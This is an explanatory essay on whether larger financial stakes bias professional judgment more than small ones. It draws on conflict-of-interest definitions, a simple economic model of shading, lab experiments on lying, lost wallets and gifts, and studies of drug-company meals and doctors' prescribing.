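# Does the Size of a Financial Stake Predict How Biased Judgment Becomes?

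## What would it mean for bias to grow with a financial stake?

Doctors choose drugs for patients, auditors sign off company accounts, analysts rate shares, and experts advise governments on which products to allow. Many of them also have a financial stake in the decision. A doctor may receive consulting fees from the drug's maker, an auditor may risk losing a client, and an analyst may own shares in the firm under review. These are conflicts of interest, and most institutions that depend on expert judgment have rules about them. Many of the rules set an amount above which a person must declare the interest, sell it or step aside. Such a threshold makes sense only if the risk of bias depends on the amount. The evidence on whether it does is hard to interpret without first defining a stake, bias, and what it would mean for one to grow with the other.

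### Conflict of interest, bias and bribery

A widely used definition of conflict of interest comes from a 2009 report by the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body now called the National Academy of Medicine. The report's chapter *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict as any set of circumstances that creates a risk of a secondary interest unduly influencing judgment about the primary one. The primary interest is the purpose a professional's judgment ought to serve, such as a patient's welfare or sound research. Secondary interests include income, promotion and favours to friends, and most of them are legitimate. The committee focused on money because it is easier to count and regulate than ambition or friendship, and explicitly rejected the idea that it did so because money corrupts more.

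Because this definition refers to a "risk," a conflict exists whether or not the money sways anybody. Not every institution defines conflicts this way. *A cross‐sectional review of policies on conflicts of interest and funding*, a 2025 survey of the manuals that medical bodies use to write treatment guidelines, found that only 19 of the 54 manuals that dealt with disclosure defined "conflict of interest." One of the 19, from the American Academy of Family Physicians, describes conditions in which a secondary interest does unduly influence judgment. With that wording, every conflict involves bias by definition, so nobody can ask how often conflicts produce bias, or how much.

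*Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* points out that an interest becomes a conflict only when somebody else is relying on the person's judgment. A woman who picks shares for her own account has an interest in their price but no conflict. She would have a conflict if she picked them for a pension fund while owning some herself.

Here, bias means a systematic shift of judgment towards the interested side, deliberate or not. "Systematic" rules out ordinary error, which scatters in both directions. Bribery differs from bias because it involves an exchange. The official summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Snyder v. United States* (2024) describes bribes as payments typically made or agreed to before an official act in order to influence it, whereas gratuities are typically paid afterwards as a reward. An official who takes a bribe for a decision she would have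 made anyway commits a crime, even though the money didn't bias her judgment. Bias can also arise without a crime, since a scrupulous doctor may lean towards a company's drug after years of friendly lunches.

The committee called it "reasonable to assume" that a larger gain is more likely to exert influence. But it also noted research suggesting that small gifts can influence decisions, sometimes without the recipient being aware of it. Both may be true. Anyone choosing a threshold needs more than an assumption about how influence changes with the size of the interest.

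### Four ways to measure a stake

A stake is whatever a person or firm stands to gain or lose financially through a judgment, including gifts, fees, shares and expected future business. Most legal thresholds measure it by the absolute amount, but $5,000 matters more to a graduate student than to a surgeon with a large private practice.

A second measure is therefore the amount as a share of the person's income or wealth. The National Academies committee recommended a similar measure, but it compared the amount with the typical income in the profession, the value of a research project, or an institution's budget, rather than the person's own finances.

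When the judge is a firm, the natural measure of its stake is the share of its revenue that comes from the payer. Auditing researchers call this client importance. A testing laboratory that earns half its revenue from one customer cannot easily afford to lose that customer, even if the sum looks modest to outsiders. The stake is the customer's future business rather than past contracts. Researchers must also choose whose revenue to count, because a fee that is negligible to a global firm may account for a third of the work of the partner who signs the report.

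The fourth measure is the amount of money that depends on the decision, calculated by multiplying the value of the holding by the percentage change expected from the decision. If an adviser owns $20,000 of shares and a favourable ruling would leave them worth 5 percent more than an unfavourable one, the ruling is worth $1,000 to her. US federal ethics law starts from this idea. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009) defines a financial interest as the potential for gain or loss from the government's action. It lists the predictable change in a holding's value and the holding's size relative to the person's assets as separate factors for officials deciding whether to grant a waiver (permission to take part despite an interest).

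One of its worked examples shows how much the measures can differ. An engineer at the Environmental Protection Agency used to work for a waste company and will receive a pension of $500 a month from it, starting at age 62. He now checks whether the company complies with the rules on hazardous waste. Twenty years of that pension would come to $120,000, which is a large stake in absolute terms. But nothing suggests that his inspections could affect the company's ability or willingness to pay, so the amount his decisions can affect is zero, and the pension does not disqualify him. This calculation of gains and losses leaves out loyalty to an old employer, but under the guidance, he should still consider whether a reasonable person would question his impartiality.

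The measures can also rank the same people in opposite orders. Suppose an official worth $10 million owns $100,000 of shares in a large company, and her ruling would move the share price by 1 percent. Her assistant has $40,000 in savings, including $10,000 in a start-up whose share price would move by 50 percent on the same ruling. The official's holding is ten times as large, but it is only 1 percent of her wealth, while the assistant's is a quarter of his. The ruling would also change the value of his holding by $5,000 and hers by only $1,000. If the assistant showed more bias, a study that measured stakes by the size of the holding would report that bias falls as stakes rise, while a study that used either of the other measures would report that it rises.

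### The possible shapes

In medical research, a dose-response relation is the way an effect changes as the dose grows. Here, the dose is the size of the financial stake and the effect is bias. Suppose judges score a product from 0 to 100, and those with no stake give it 50 on average. Bias is then the number of points above 50. Each row below uses invented figures to show one possible relation between stake and bias.

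| Shape | $0 | $100 | $200 | $300 | $400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steady rise | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Jump at the first dollar | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Levelling off | 0 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Reversal | 0 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Late start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 8 |

The effect of a rule that ignores stakes of up to $200 depends on how bias grows. If bias rises steadily, the rule allows up to four points of it, and halving the threshold would halve that. There is no natural place to set the threshold, but the effect of moving it is predictable, so legislators can negotiate over it sensibly. If bias jumps at the first dollar, the rule exempts people who are exactly as biased as those it covers, and only a threshold of zero would help. Levelling off is nearly as awkward, because someone with a $200 stake already has six of the seven points of bias. The threshold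 then has to be very low, and fine distinctions among large stakes achieve nothing.

If smaller stakes bias judgment more than larger ones, a rule that applies only above a threshold applies to the wrong people. This could happen if large sums attract scrutiny or put the judge on guard, while small ones go unnoticed. If the size of a stake is unrelated to bias, the threshold does nothing about bias, and its defenders would have to appeal to public confidence, which the National Academies committee counted as a separate purpose of such policies.

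A late start, where bias appears only above a certain stake, would best support a de minimis exemption, which treats interests below a set amount as too small to matter. The Code of Federal Regulations justifies its exemptions on the ground that the interests they cover are "too remote or too inconsequential" to affect an employee's integrity. A steady rise could also support the exemption if the slope is gentle.

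Telling these shapes apart requires data on several sizes of stake, including small ones. A study that compares paid people with unpaid people has only two points, and a difference between them fits every row except the first. If the smallest stake in the data is $200, a jump and a levelling-off both start at six. Distinguishing them requires data on smaller stakes, which a database that leaves out small payments doesn't have.

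Whether bias appears to grow steadily also depends on the chart's scale. Suppose bias is two points at $10, four at $100 and six at $1,000. If each step along the axis is a tenfold increase in the stake, these points form a straight line, and a paper might fairly describe a steady increase. In plain dollars the curve flattens almost at once, because the first $10 adds as much bias as the last $900.

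### Why field studies can mislead

In an experiment, the researcher assigns stakes at random. Outside experiments, the payer usually decides who gets what, and usually for a reason. Money may therefore go to people who already favour the payer, a problem called selection. For example, three doctors might prescribe a company's drug to 20, 40 and 60 percent of their eligible patients. The company pays the first nothing, buys the second a few lunches, and gives the third $5,000 in speaking fees because an enthusiast makes a good speaker. None of them changes what they prescribe in response. A researcher who compared payments with prescriptions would still find a dose-response relation, with better-paid doctors prescribing more of the drug.

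Selection can also hide an effect. If a company spends most on the doctors who resist its drug, the payments may increase their prescribing considerably and still leave them prescribing less than other doctors. Comparing the same doctors before and after a payment removes much of this problem. Some remains because a company may choose to pay doctors whose enthusiasm for the drug is already growing.

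Dollar totals can also reflect more than the size of the stake. Fifty $20 lunches and one $1,000 cheque add up to the same annual total, but the doctor who had the lunches has met the sales representative fifty times. The National Academies committee treated the length and closeness of a relationship as a risk separate from its dollar value, and suggested that small gifts may work by keeping a relationship going. If so, a study could find that bias rises with the dollar total when the repeated conversations are the cause. Audit fees raise a similar problem because a larger fee may pay for more hours and a more thorough audit, which would improve the auditor's judgment even as the larger stake pushed it towards bias.

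The hardest problem in measuring bias is that nobody may know the right answer. Many professional decisions are close calls with decent reasons on each side, and even competent reviewers may be unable to assess them until the damage is done. Researchers instead compare conflicted judges with unconflicted ones, wait to see how events turn out, or check a judge's conclusion against the judge's own data. *Ten years later* (Torgerson, Wayant and colleagues, 2022), a review of research since the Institute's report, describes an example of the last method. Yank and colleagues examined meta-analyses, which pool the results of several trials, of drugs for high blood pressure. Industry sponsorship was associated with more favourable conclusions but not with more favourable results, so the bias must have entered in the interpretation of those results.

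Another approach is to remove the suspect evidence and see what changes. In *The Impact of Drug Trials With Financial Conflict of Interests*, a team based mainly at Lanzhou University recalculated 48 meta-analyses after dropping every trial with industry funding or with authors who had industry ties. The conclusion about whether the drug worked changed in five of them. (The paper prints this as 13.16 percent, although five of 48 is 10.4 percent.) Four of the five went from statistically significant to not significant. This is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because dropping trials for any reason leaves fewer patients, which makes significance harder to reach.

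The evidence from trials in general is mixed. Torgerson and colleagues cite some studies in which authors with conflicts of interest report positive outcomes more often, and others that find no association. Recording only whether an author has financial ties cannot show whether bias grows with the size of the stake.

### Odds ratios, averages and individuals

Field studies often report their results as odds ratios. Suppose 60 of 100 advisers who own shares in a company vote to approve its product, compared with 40 of 100 advisers who own none. The odds of approval are 60 to 40, or 1.5, for the shareholders and 40 to 60, or 0.67, for the others. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.25, where 1 would mean no difference. The shareholders are only 1.5 times as likely to approve, however, because 60 percent is 1.5 times 40 percent. Two studies with the same odds ratio may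 also describe quite different amounts of bias. Approval rates of 90 and 80 percent also give a ratio of 2.25, but the gap between them is 10 percentage points instead of 20.

People often confuse whether money shifts the average judgment with whether it can be used to identify who is biased. In the example, if the shares caused the whole gap and pushed nobody the other way, they produced 20 of the 60 approvals, which is a serious distortion. But the other 40 shareholders would have approved without any shares, and the record of holdings is a poor way to identify who was biased because it doesn't show which 40 they were.

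A link between stake size and bias can be strong enough to matter a great deal across a thousand decisions and still be nearly useless for telling which of two advisers to distrust. Geneticists face the same problem when they try to predict disease. *Interpretation of Genetic Association Studies* gives figures for a yes-or-no marker that flags 80 percent of people with a disease. If the odds ratio is 1.5, the marker also flags about 73 percent of people without the disease. That share falls to 29 percent at an odds ratio of 10 and 7 percent at 50. The same arithmetic applies when an ethics office treats a stake above some sum as a test for bias.

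Conflict-of-interest rules can still rest on what is true on average, because a rule about recusal (stepping aside from a decision) applies to everyone in a given position. The National Academies committee insisted that finding a conflict is a judgment about the situation, not about the professional in it. Accusing a named person of bias, however, requires evidence about that person.

Averages can also mislead about the shape of the relation. If ten advisers each show no bias until the stake reaches a certain threshold and ten points of bias from then on, and their thresholds are spaced evenly from $50 to $500, the group's average bias rises by one point for every $50. At $250 the average is five points, but five of the advisers are biased by ten points and the other five are not biased at all.

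## Why might a small sum sway judgment as much as a large one, and what do experiments show?

Economists have traditionally assumed that people weigh what they would gain by being dishonest against what they would lose, which implies that bias rises steadily with the stake. Small changes to this assumption produce very different relationships between stake and bias, including some in which $20 biases a judgment as much as $2,000 would.

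### A simple model of shading

Suppose a consultant scores a product, and the seller pays her k dollars for every point she adds to her honest score. If she adds s points, she earns ks dollars, but she also has to invent arguments, risk her reputation and feel uneasy. The first point is easy to defend and each further point is harder, so let these burdens be equivalent to losing cs²/2 dollars in total, where c is larger for people or cases in which inflating the score is more difficult. At s points, the burden grows by cs dollars per additional point. She keeps adding points until this equals the k dollars she earns per point, which happens when s = k/c, so doubling the pay per point doubles the bias.

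If c is 1, she adds one point when the seller pays $1 a point, three points at $3 and ten points at $10. After subtracting the cost, she gains k²/(2c), or $0.50, $4.50 and $50.

Now suppose she thinks of herself as honest, and any shading would spoil that self-image. The loss is a fixed amount, F, however many points she adds, so she will shade only if k²/(2c) is more than F. If losing her self-image is as bad as losing $2, she stays honest at $1 a point, because she would gain only $0.50 by shading. At $3 a point she would gain $4.50, so she adds the full three points. As the rate rises past $2, where she breaks even, her shading jumps from zero to just over two points.

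Finally, suppose there is a limit to what she can believe or defend. A score more than five points too high would look absurd to her or her colleagues. At $10 a point, she would like to add ten points but stops at five.

| Pay per point (k) | Smooth cost only (c = 1) | With a fixed cost of 2 | With a fixed cost of 2 and a limit of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| $10 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

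With both additions, she shows no bias at low rates, then her bias jumps, rises for a while and levels off. A rule would allow none of her bias if it exempted only rates below $2, but would allow her maximum bias if it exempted rates up to $5.

Shading also costs her less when a product is a close call, because an extra point or two is easy to defend and she may not feel dishonest. If c is 0.1, there is no fixed cost and the limit is still five points, then 50 cents a point is enough to take her to the limit, and $10 a point does no more. Her shading very nearly jumps to the limit at the first dollar because it costs her so little.

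Bias can even fall as the stake grows, if people feel worse about lying for a lot of money than for a little. Suppose the fixed cost is $2 when the rate is $3 a point, but $40 when the rate is $10. With c back at 1 and a limit of five points, the most she could gain at $10 a point, before the fixed cost, is $37.50. That is less than $40, so she stays honest, although she would still shade her judgment at $3 a point.

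### Gratitude and self-deception

The consultant in this model acts deliberately, and her pay depends on what she says. Neither has to be true of a doctor who had lunch with a sales representative last week. Psychologists and economists have two other explanations for how the lunch might affect his judgment.

One possible reason is reciprocity, the feeling that a favour calls for a favour in return. *You owe me* (Romagnoli, 2017), an article for the American Economic Association, describes a case that the economist Klaus Schmidt remembered from his youth. His father worked for a company that sold fertilisers and pesticides to farmers, who left the choice of product to buyers from a kind of co-operative. The company invited those buyers to the Cologne carnival, paid for the hotel and entertained them. A buyer chose a pesticide after the trip, so his choice could not affect whether he received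 it. If the stake is the amount of money that depends on the decision, his was zero unless he hoped for another invitation.

If people reciprocate because they received a favour, whatever it cost, bias jumps at the first gift and stays flat as gifts get larger. But bias rises steadily with the size of the gift in someone who believes that a large favour deserves a large return.

The other explanation is motivated reasoning, which means reaching the conclusion one wants by weighing evidence unevenly, usually without noticing. An adviser who would earn more if product A were better may look harder for flaws in product B and stop looking once A is ahead. She then recommends A sincerely. Because she doesn't think she has lied, her wish to see herself as honest doesn't restrain her, and the evidence is the main limit on her bias. If the evidence is ambiguous, a small sum may bias her judgment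 as much as a large one. If it plainly favours B, even a large sum may not convince her that A is better, though it might lead her to lie.

Paying people to be accurate should discourage deliberate shading, but it will do much less against motivated reasoning, because someone reasoning that way already believes she is accurate. Motivated reasoning can only operate if she knows about her interest while weighing the evidence.

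### Lying about dice

Most experiments on the size of a stake concern outright lying. In the standard task, a participant rolls a die in private, reports the number, and receives more money for a higher report. Honest reports of a fair die average 3.5, so the experimenter can tell from a group's average how much the group lied, though not whether a particular person did.

The 2019 version of *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) pooled 90 studies of this kind, with 44,390 participants in 47 countries. On its scale, 0 means that a group earned what honest reports would have paid, and 1 means that everyone claimed the maximum. The average was 0.234. In a task that paid between nothing and $1, where honest participants would earn 50 cents on average, a score of 0.234 would mean average earnings of about 62 cents.

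The difference between the lowest and highest payment ranged from a few cents to $50 and averaged $4.48. Across all 429 versions of the task, an extra dollar was associated with an average report 0.005 lower. Within the 11 studies that varied the payment, an extra dollar raised the average report by 0.003. These effects are tiny per dollar, but over $50 they would add up to a fall of 0.25 or a rise of 0.15, which are not tiny on a scale from 0 to 1. The case for a flat relation therefore rests more on the estimates' opposite signs than on their small size. It is also supported by tasks with six outcomes, where the pattern of reports did not differ systematically between the lowest-paid and highest-paid quarters of participants.

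Honest groups would score zero, so a flat line at 0.234 still shows bias. If people report honestly when they have nothing to gain, bias seems to jump within the first few cents and then level off. Some participants also apparently preferred a smaller or less suspicious lie to the best-paid one, since in nearly every version with six outcomes, the second-highest was reported more than a sixth of the time.

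To find out what kept people from lying more, Abeler and colleagues ran further experiments with more than 1,600 participants. In one, people drew from an urn with two possible outcomes, and the experimenters varied the chance of drawing the better-paid one. When that chance rose from 10 to 60 percent, the share of people who falsely claimed the better-paid outcome rose by almost 30 percentage points. A false claim of a common outcome arouses little suspicion. In another experiment, people exaggerated less when a computer recorded what they had drawn. Only two of the explanations tested fitted all the results, and both combined a wish to be honest with a wish to look honest.

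The urn experiment may be more relevant to professional judgment than the payment figures. Giving a decent product a favourable report is like claiming to have drawn a common outcome, because many honest reviewers would also report favourably. If plausibility affects advisers as much as it affected these participants, how close the decision is could matter more than the fee.

Kajackaite and Gneezy (2017) went further in removing the fear of exposure. They ran 17 versions of the task with 1,303 people and paid up to $50, the top of the range. They compared reports of a physical outcome with reports of whether a prediction held only in the participant's mind had come true. According to Abeler and colleagues, people claimed more successes when reporting on their private predictions. In the model, removing the risk of exposure gives people less reason not to lie, so the size of the payment can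 matter more.

The size of the payment does seem to matter more when another person relies on what the liar says. *The truth about lies* (2019) pooled 565 experiments, including sender-receiver games, in which one player has information that another needs and can mislead them about it. Larger payments went with more dishonesty in these games, but not in solitary tasks such as reporting a die roll. An adviser is more like the sender than like someone rolling dice alone, so this is a serious objection to the idea that stakes don't matter. But the result is hard to interpret, because a sender has to guess whether the other player will believe her, and her message may reflect that guess as well as her willingness to lie.

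### Lost wallets

In one large field experiment, people were more honest when the sum was larger. Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, in *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), handed in 17,303 wallets at banks, hotels, museums, police stations and other public places in 355 cities across 40 countries. Each wallet was a transparent card case containing a shopping list and three business cards with the owner's email address. Nearly all also held a key. Each time, a research assistant told an employee at the counter about finding the wallet in the street, asked the employee to take care of it, and left.

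Some wallets contained no money and others contained the local equivalent of $13.45. Employees contacted the owner 40 percent of the time when the wallet was empty and 51 percent of the time when it contained money. The rate was higher for wallets with money in 38 of the 40 countries. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the team also tested wallets containing $94.15. The rate there rose from 46 percent with no money to 61 percent with the smaller sum and 72 percent with the larger one.

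Few people expected this. When the team asked 299 members of the public to predict the American results, their average guesses fell from 73 percent for an empty wallet to 55 percent for the one with the most money. A group of 279 academic economists did better but still predicted a slight fall, from 69 to 66 percent.

Fear of punishment doesn't seem to explain the result, because security cameras, onlookers and differences in state law made little difference to the pattern. The wallets that the team collected still held more than 98 percent of the money, so employees were not returning the wallets and keeping the cash. In surveys, people did not expect a bigger reward for returning a bigger sum, but they said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it had more money in it. Cohn and colleagues concluded that the psychological burden of dishonesty can grow faster than the gain.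 This matches the version of the model in which the consultant shades at $3 a point but not at $10.

Concern for the owner also affected whether employees returned the wallets. When the team left out the key, which was useful only to the owner, returns fell by 9.2 percentage points. This concern makes it risky to apply the result to advisers, because the harm to the owner grew with the temptation. Every extra dollar an employee could have kept was a dollar the owner would have lost, but a doctor's consulting fee can double without increasing the harm from a poor prescription.

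Keeping a stranger's cash is also clearly wrong, whereas an adviser who gives a sponsor's product the benefit of the doubt may never have to see herself as a thief. The wallet results are therefore good evidence that large sums can make people more reluctant to commit open dishonesty, but only weak evidence that large fees make advisers less biased.

### Gifts to someone who chooses for others

In *You Owe Me*, Malmendier and Schmidt (2017) studied a situation much closer to a conflict of interest. Students in Munich played a game in which a decision maker chose between two products on behalf of a client. Each product was a lottery with two equally likely payoffs, so it was easy to see which was worth more. The decision maker received a fixed wage of 20 tokens a round. Before anyone saw the products, one of the two producers could keep a token or pass it to the decision maker, who then received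 two. The producer whose product she chose earned 16 tokens, and the other earned nothing.

The players were anonymous and changed partners every round, and the producers never learned what the decision maker had chosen. She therefore had nothing to gain by returning the favour, and the gift was no indication of the product's quality.

In the working-paper version, Malmendier and Schmidt (2012) report that when gifts were impossible, decision makers chose a particular producer's product 34 percent of the time, much as their clients would have. They chose it 68 percent of the time after the producer gave them a gift, and 21 percent of the time when the producer could have given one but didn't. In some rounds, the giver's product was so much worse that no sensible buyer would have wanted it. Almost half the decision makers who had received a gift still chose it, compared with fewer than 10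 percent when gifts were impossible.

The experimenters then tripled the gift to six tokens, almost a third of the wage for a round. The share of decisions in the giver's favour fell from 68 to 50 percent. After adjusting for differences between the participants, Malmendier and Schmidt estimate the effect of the small gift at 29 percentage points and that of the large one at 16, in the online appendix to the published version. The difference of 13 points has a p-value of 0.099, which means that if gift size didn't matter, chance would produce a difference at least that large about one time in ten. This is too weak to establish that small gifts sway decisions more than large ones, but it does suggest that tripling the gift didn't increase its effect. A gift that cost the producer more than the decision maker received still had an effect of 22 points.

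Malmendier and Schmidt think expectations explain why the larger gift had less effect. Producers passed on the large gift 92 percent of the time and the small one about 71 percent of the time, so the large gift may have seemed less generous because it was almost automatic. If expectations matter most, then outside the laboratory a routine $20 lunch might have little effect and a surprise one a larger effect. The large gift may also have looked more like an attempt to buy a decision, which put some people on guard. If that suspicion matters more, companies would do better to keep their gifts small whether or not anyone expects them.

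An experiment by Falk (2007), cited by Malmendier and Schmidt, shows however that reciprocity can grow with the size of the gift. A charity wrote to 10,000 potential donors. Enclosing a small gift increased the frequency of donations by 17 percent, and enclosing a large one increased it by 75 percent. But the recipients were deciding whether to spend their own money on a good cause, so they had less reason to resist the influence than someone entrusted with a client's money.

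The word "owe" in the paper's title may also be a little misleading. When Malmendier and Schmidt asked decision makers about their motives, two-thirds strongly agreed that they liked a producer who had given them something better than the other producer had, while only a fifth strongly agreed that they felt obliged to buy the product. Affection may work differently from debt, because a debt ends once it is repaid.

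When decision makers bought the product for themselves, a gift had a smaller effect, and it had none if the giver's product was much worse. In another version, the client could offer the decision maker a tenth of the profits. When the client did so, the gift's effect again disappeared for the much worse product. The better product was worth six tokens more, so choosing it earned the decision maker only an extra 0.6 of a token, less than a third of the gift she had already received. Either a very small financial incentive was enough to outweigh the gift, or the offer worked as a rival gift. When clients could have offered a share but didn't, two-thirds of the decision makers who had received a gift chose the much worse product.

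### Advice that the adviser believes

The decision makers in Munich mostly knew what they were doing, since their estimates at the end of the game of how often they had chosen what their clients wanted were accurate on average. In *Bribing the Self* (2020), Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues looked for bias that people hide from themselves. Advisers recommended one of two investments to a client and earned a commission that depended on their recommendation. Some advisers learned which investment would pay them before they evaluated the two, while others learned about the commission only after evaluating both privately. The experiments had more than 2,000 participants, according to RIA Intel's *Advisor Ethics Can Resemble a House of Mirrors*.

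Advisers who knew about their commission from the start gave more biased advice than those who learned about it after forming an opinion. Both groups knew about the money when they made their recommendation, so the bias did not depend only on weighing the commission against the downsides of lying. Those who learned late found it harder to persuade themselves of something other than what they already thought. Knowing early also changed what advisers believed about the investments and which ones they preferred. The bias persisted when advisers had only a minimal justification for the recommendation that paid them, and vanished when the experimenters removed every justification.

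In the model, having a justification makes it easier for an adviser to slant her advice. She can recommend the investment that pays her and still feel honest if she has some other reason to prefer it. Without one, she would have to lie outright. This could explain why the same commission biases advice in one case and not in another.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias*, tested whether people believe their own biased judgments. They gave participants roles connected to an interested party and asked them for both public and private valuations. Participants earned money for accurate private valuations, so anyone who had knowingly exaggerated in public had a reason to correct the figure in private. The private valuations were still biased in the same direction as the public ones. Motivated reasoning would produce this result, because people can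 only correct a bias they know about.

The timing experiment shows that the same sum can produce different amounts of bias, and the valuation experiment shows that bias can persist even when people are paid to be accurate. Neither experiment establishes how bias changes with the size of the stake. Larger commissions could still cause more bias, perhaps because a person with more to gain tries harder to find a justification.

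### Which explanations survive?

A model with only a smoothly increasing aversion to lying fits the solitary lying tasks poorly. It implies that a person who lies a little for $1 will lie more for $10, but lying hardly changed over a much wider range of payments. The sender-receiver games give a version of the model some support, since they suggest that money matters more when there is somebody to mislead. The model fits the solitary tasks better if it also includes a fixed aversion that varies from person to person and a limit on how far people will go. In those tasks, some people lie for any gain, others don't lie for any sum offered, and those who do lie often claim less than the maximum.

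Reciprocity explains why the decision makers in Munich favoured producers who could do nothing more for them. Neither an aversion to lying nor self-deception explains this, because they had nothing to gain from the choice and mostly knew they were favouring the giver. Motivated reasoning explains why timing and justifications affected the investment advisers, and why paying people for accuracy didn't remove the bias from private valuations.

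These explanations can operate together. A sponsor's lunch may make a doctor like the sponsor, which gives him a reason to want its drug to be good, and he may then interpret an ambiguous trial in the drug's favor. A larger payment could make him like the sponsor more without changing how he interprets the trial, because the results can be read only so favorably. How much his judgment shifts would then depend as much on the ambiguity of the trial as on the payment.

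### From a few dollars to a fortune

All these experiments used small sums. The most at stake was $50 in the lying tasks and $94.15 in the wallets. Participants in the Munich experiment earned about €12.50 on average for an hour that included 20 rounds, so even the large gift was worth less than a euro. Newer experiments on stakes still use similar amounts. *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games* (Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat, 2025) compared payments of £1 and £5 with no payment among 1,195 people, though it studied generosity rather than bias.

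A flat line over such a range is weak evidence about what happens beyond it. Suppose that 25 people in a hundred will lie for a few cents, while the other 75 won't lie for less than $10,000. Every experiment with payments between a few cents and $50 will find 25 liars, so the stake will seem not to matter, even though all 100 people would lie for $20,000. The same problem arises for a single person in the model, because a consultant with a break-even rate of $2 a point behaves identically at 10 cents and at $1.90.

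The results for small stakes are easier to apply outside the laboratory, where a $20 lunch is also a small sum. The experiments show that gifts and commissions of this size can bias people who have nothing else at stake, so small sums are not always too small to matter. The size of the effect on professionals is less certain. In the lying tasks, students lied more than other participants, and nobody had a licence or a career to lose. But the Munich experiment deliberately excluded friendship, repeated contact and the hope of further gifts, all of which could make a real sales representative's lunch more influential than an anonymous token.

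Large stakes create conditions that small ones don't. A person whose mortgage depends on a client may feel fear as well as gratitude, and has more reason to construct a justification. The same person may also face scrutiny from auditors, journalists and colleagues who would ignore a free lunch. The financial pressure and the scrutiny could push bias in opposite directions, and raising a payment from $1 to $50 tests neither. A university laboratory can't match the year's salary that some companies can offer for a favourable opinion.

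## Do larger drug-company payments change prescribing more than small ones?

Drug companies' payments to American doctors range from sandwiches to tens of thousands of dollars in speaking fees. The companies must report these payments publicly, so researchers can study much larger stakes than a laboratory could offer. Doctors who receive more money tend to prescribe more of the promoted drug, but a payment a hundred times as large has far less than a hundred times the effect.

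### Matching payments to prescriptions

The payments appear in Open Payments, a federal database created under the Physician Payments Sunshine Act. Since August 2013, makers of drugs and medical devices have had to report the meals, fees, travel and other benefits they give doctors. Each entry lists the doctor's name, the date, the value, the type of payment and usually the product the company was promoting.

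The prescribing data come from Medicare Part D, the federal programme that covers drugs for mostly older Americans. Its public files show how many prescriptions each doctor wrote for each drug in a year. Researchers match these files to Open Payments by the doctor's name and address or identification number, then calculate how often each doctor chose the promoted drug over similar ones. They assume that doctors who don't appear in Open Payments received nothing.

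Companies report payments but not conversations, so this method can't distinguish a doctor who talked to a sales representative without accepting lunch from one who never met her. Huang, Li and Basu also note in *The role of physician altruism in the physician-industry relationship* that about 15 percent of payments have only a vague label, such as "general therapies," which makes them hard to connect with a particular drug.

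### One cheap meal

In *Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals and physician prescribing patterns for medicare beneficiaries* (2016), DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues used these records to study the most-prescribed brand-name drug in each of four types of medicine. The drugs were rosuvastatin (Crestor), which lowers cholesterol; nebivolol (Bystolic) and olmesartan (Benicar), which treat high blood pressure; and desvenlafaxine (Pristiq), an antidepressant. All four competed with cheaper generics. The study covered 279,669 doctors who had written more than 20 Medicare prescriptions for at least one of the four types.

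Between August and December 2013, companies made 63,524 payments to these doctors in connection with the four drugs. About 95 percent of the payments were meals, worth less than $20 on average, and MinnPost (2016) reported a total value of $1.4 million for all the payments. Doctors outnumbered payments by more than four to one, so most doctors received nothing.

DeJong and colleagues compared doctors who had accepted a single meal promoting a drug with doctors who had accepted none. Among those who had accepted a meal, the odds of choosing the promoted drug over others of its type were 1.18 times as high for rosuvastatin, 1.52 times for olmesartan, 1.70 times for nebivolol and 2.18 times for desvenlafaxine. The team adjusted these odds ratios for many differences between doctors, including specialty, region, experience and how often they prescribed brand-name drugs in general, according to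 TCTMD's *When Industry Pays for Meals, Physicians Are More Likely to Prescribe*. A general preference for brand-name drugs therefore can't easily explain the results, but doctors who accepted a meal could already have favored the promoted drug.

The differences look smaller in percentage points. According to Fierce Pharma, doctors who accepted no Crestor meals chose it for slightly more than 8 percent of their prescriptions for statins, which lower cholesterol. Starting from 8 percent, an odds ratio of 1.18 gives 9.3 percent. Desvenlafaxine made up 0.6 percent of prescriptions for drugs of its type, and an odds ratio of 2.18 would raise that to about 1.3 percent. Desvenlafaxine therefore gained fewer percentage points than Crestor, although it had the largest odds ratio and Crestor had the smallest.

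The dates also make it hard to tell what caused what. The payment records covered only the last five months of 2013, while the prescription records covered the whole year. A lunch in November can't have caused a prescription the previous March, although an earlier lunch that nobody had to report might have.

### From one meal to several

Prescribing rose further among doctors who accepted more meals. Medical Xpress' *Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals associated with higher prescribing rates* (2016) reports that doctors who received meals on at least four days prescribed nebivolol, for example, at 5.4 times the rate of doctors who received no meals for it. These figures are roughly comparable to the odds ratios for a single meal because each drug had a small share of its market, which makes the odds ratios close to ratios of prescribing rates.

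| Drug | One meal, odds ratio | Meals on four or more days, ratio of rates | Meals needed if each added as much as the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosuvastatin | 1.18 | 1.8 | 4.4 |
| Nebivolol | 1.70 | 5.4 | 6.3 |
| Olmesartan | 1.52 | 4.5 | 6.7 |
| Desvenlafaxine | 2.18 | 3.4 | 2.0 |

The last column tests whether prescribing rose steadily with each meal. Doctors who had one nebivolol meal prescribed the drug at a rate 70 percent above that of doctors who had none. If each further meal added the same amount, the rate would reach 5.4 times the starting level after about six meals. Six is a plausible average for doctors who had at least four, so the nebivolol figures fit a steady rise, as do those for rosuvastatin and olmesartan. For desvenlafaxine, a steady rise would have reached 3.4 times the starting level after only two meals. Doctors in that group had at least four, so the later meals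 must have added less than the first.

None of the four drugs shows a jump in prescribing at the first meal followed by no further change. For nebivolol and olmesartan, the first meal accounts for only about a sixth of the difference in prescribing between doctors who received no meals and those who received many.

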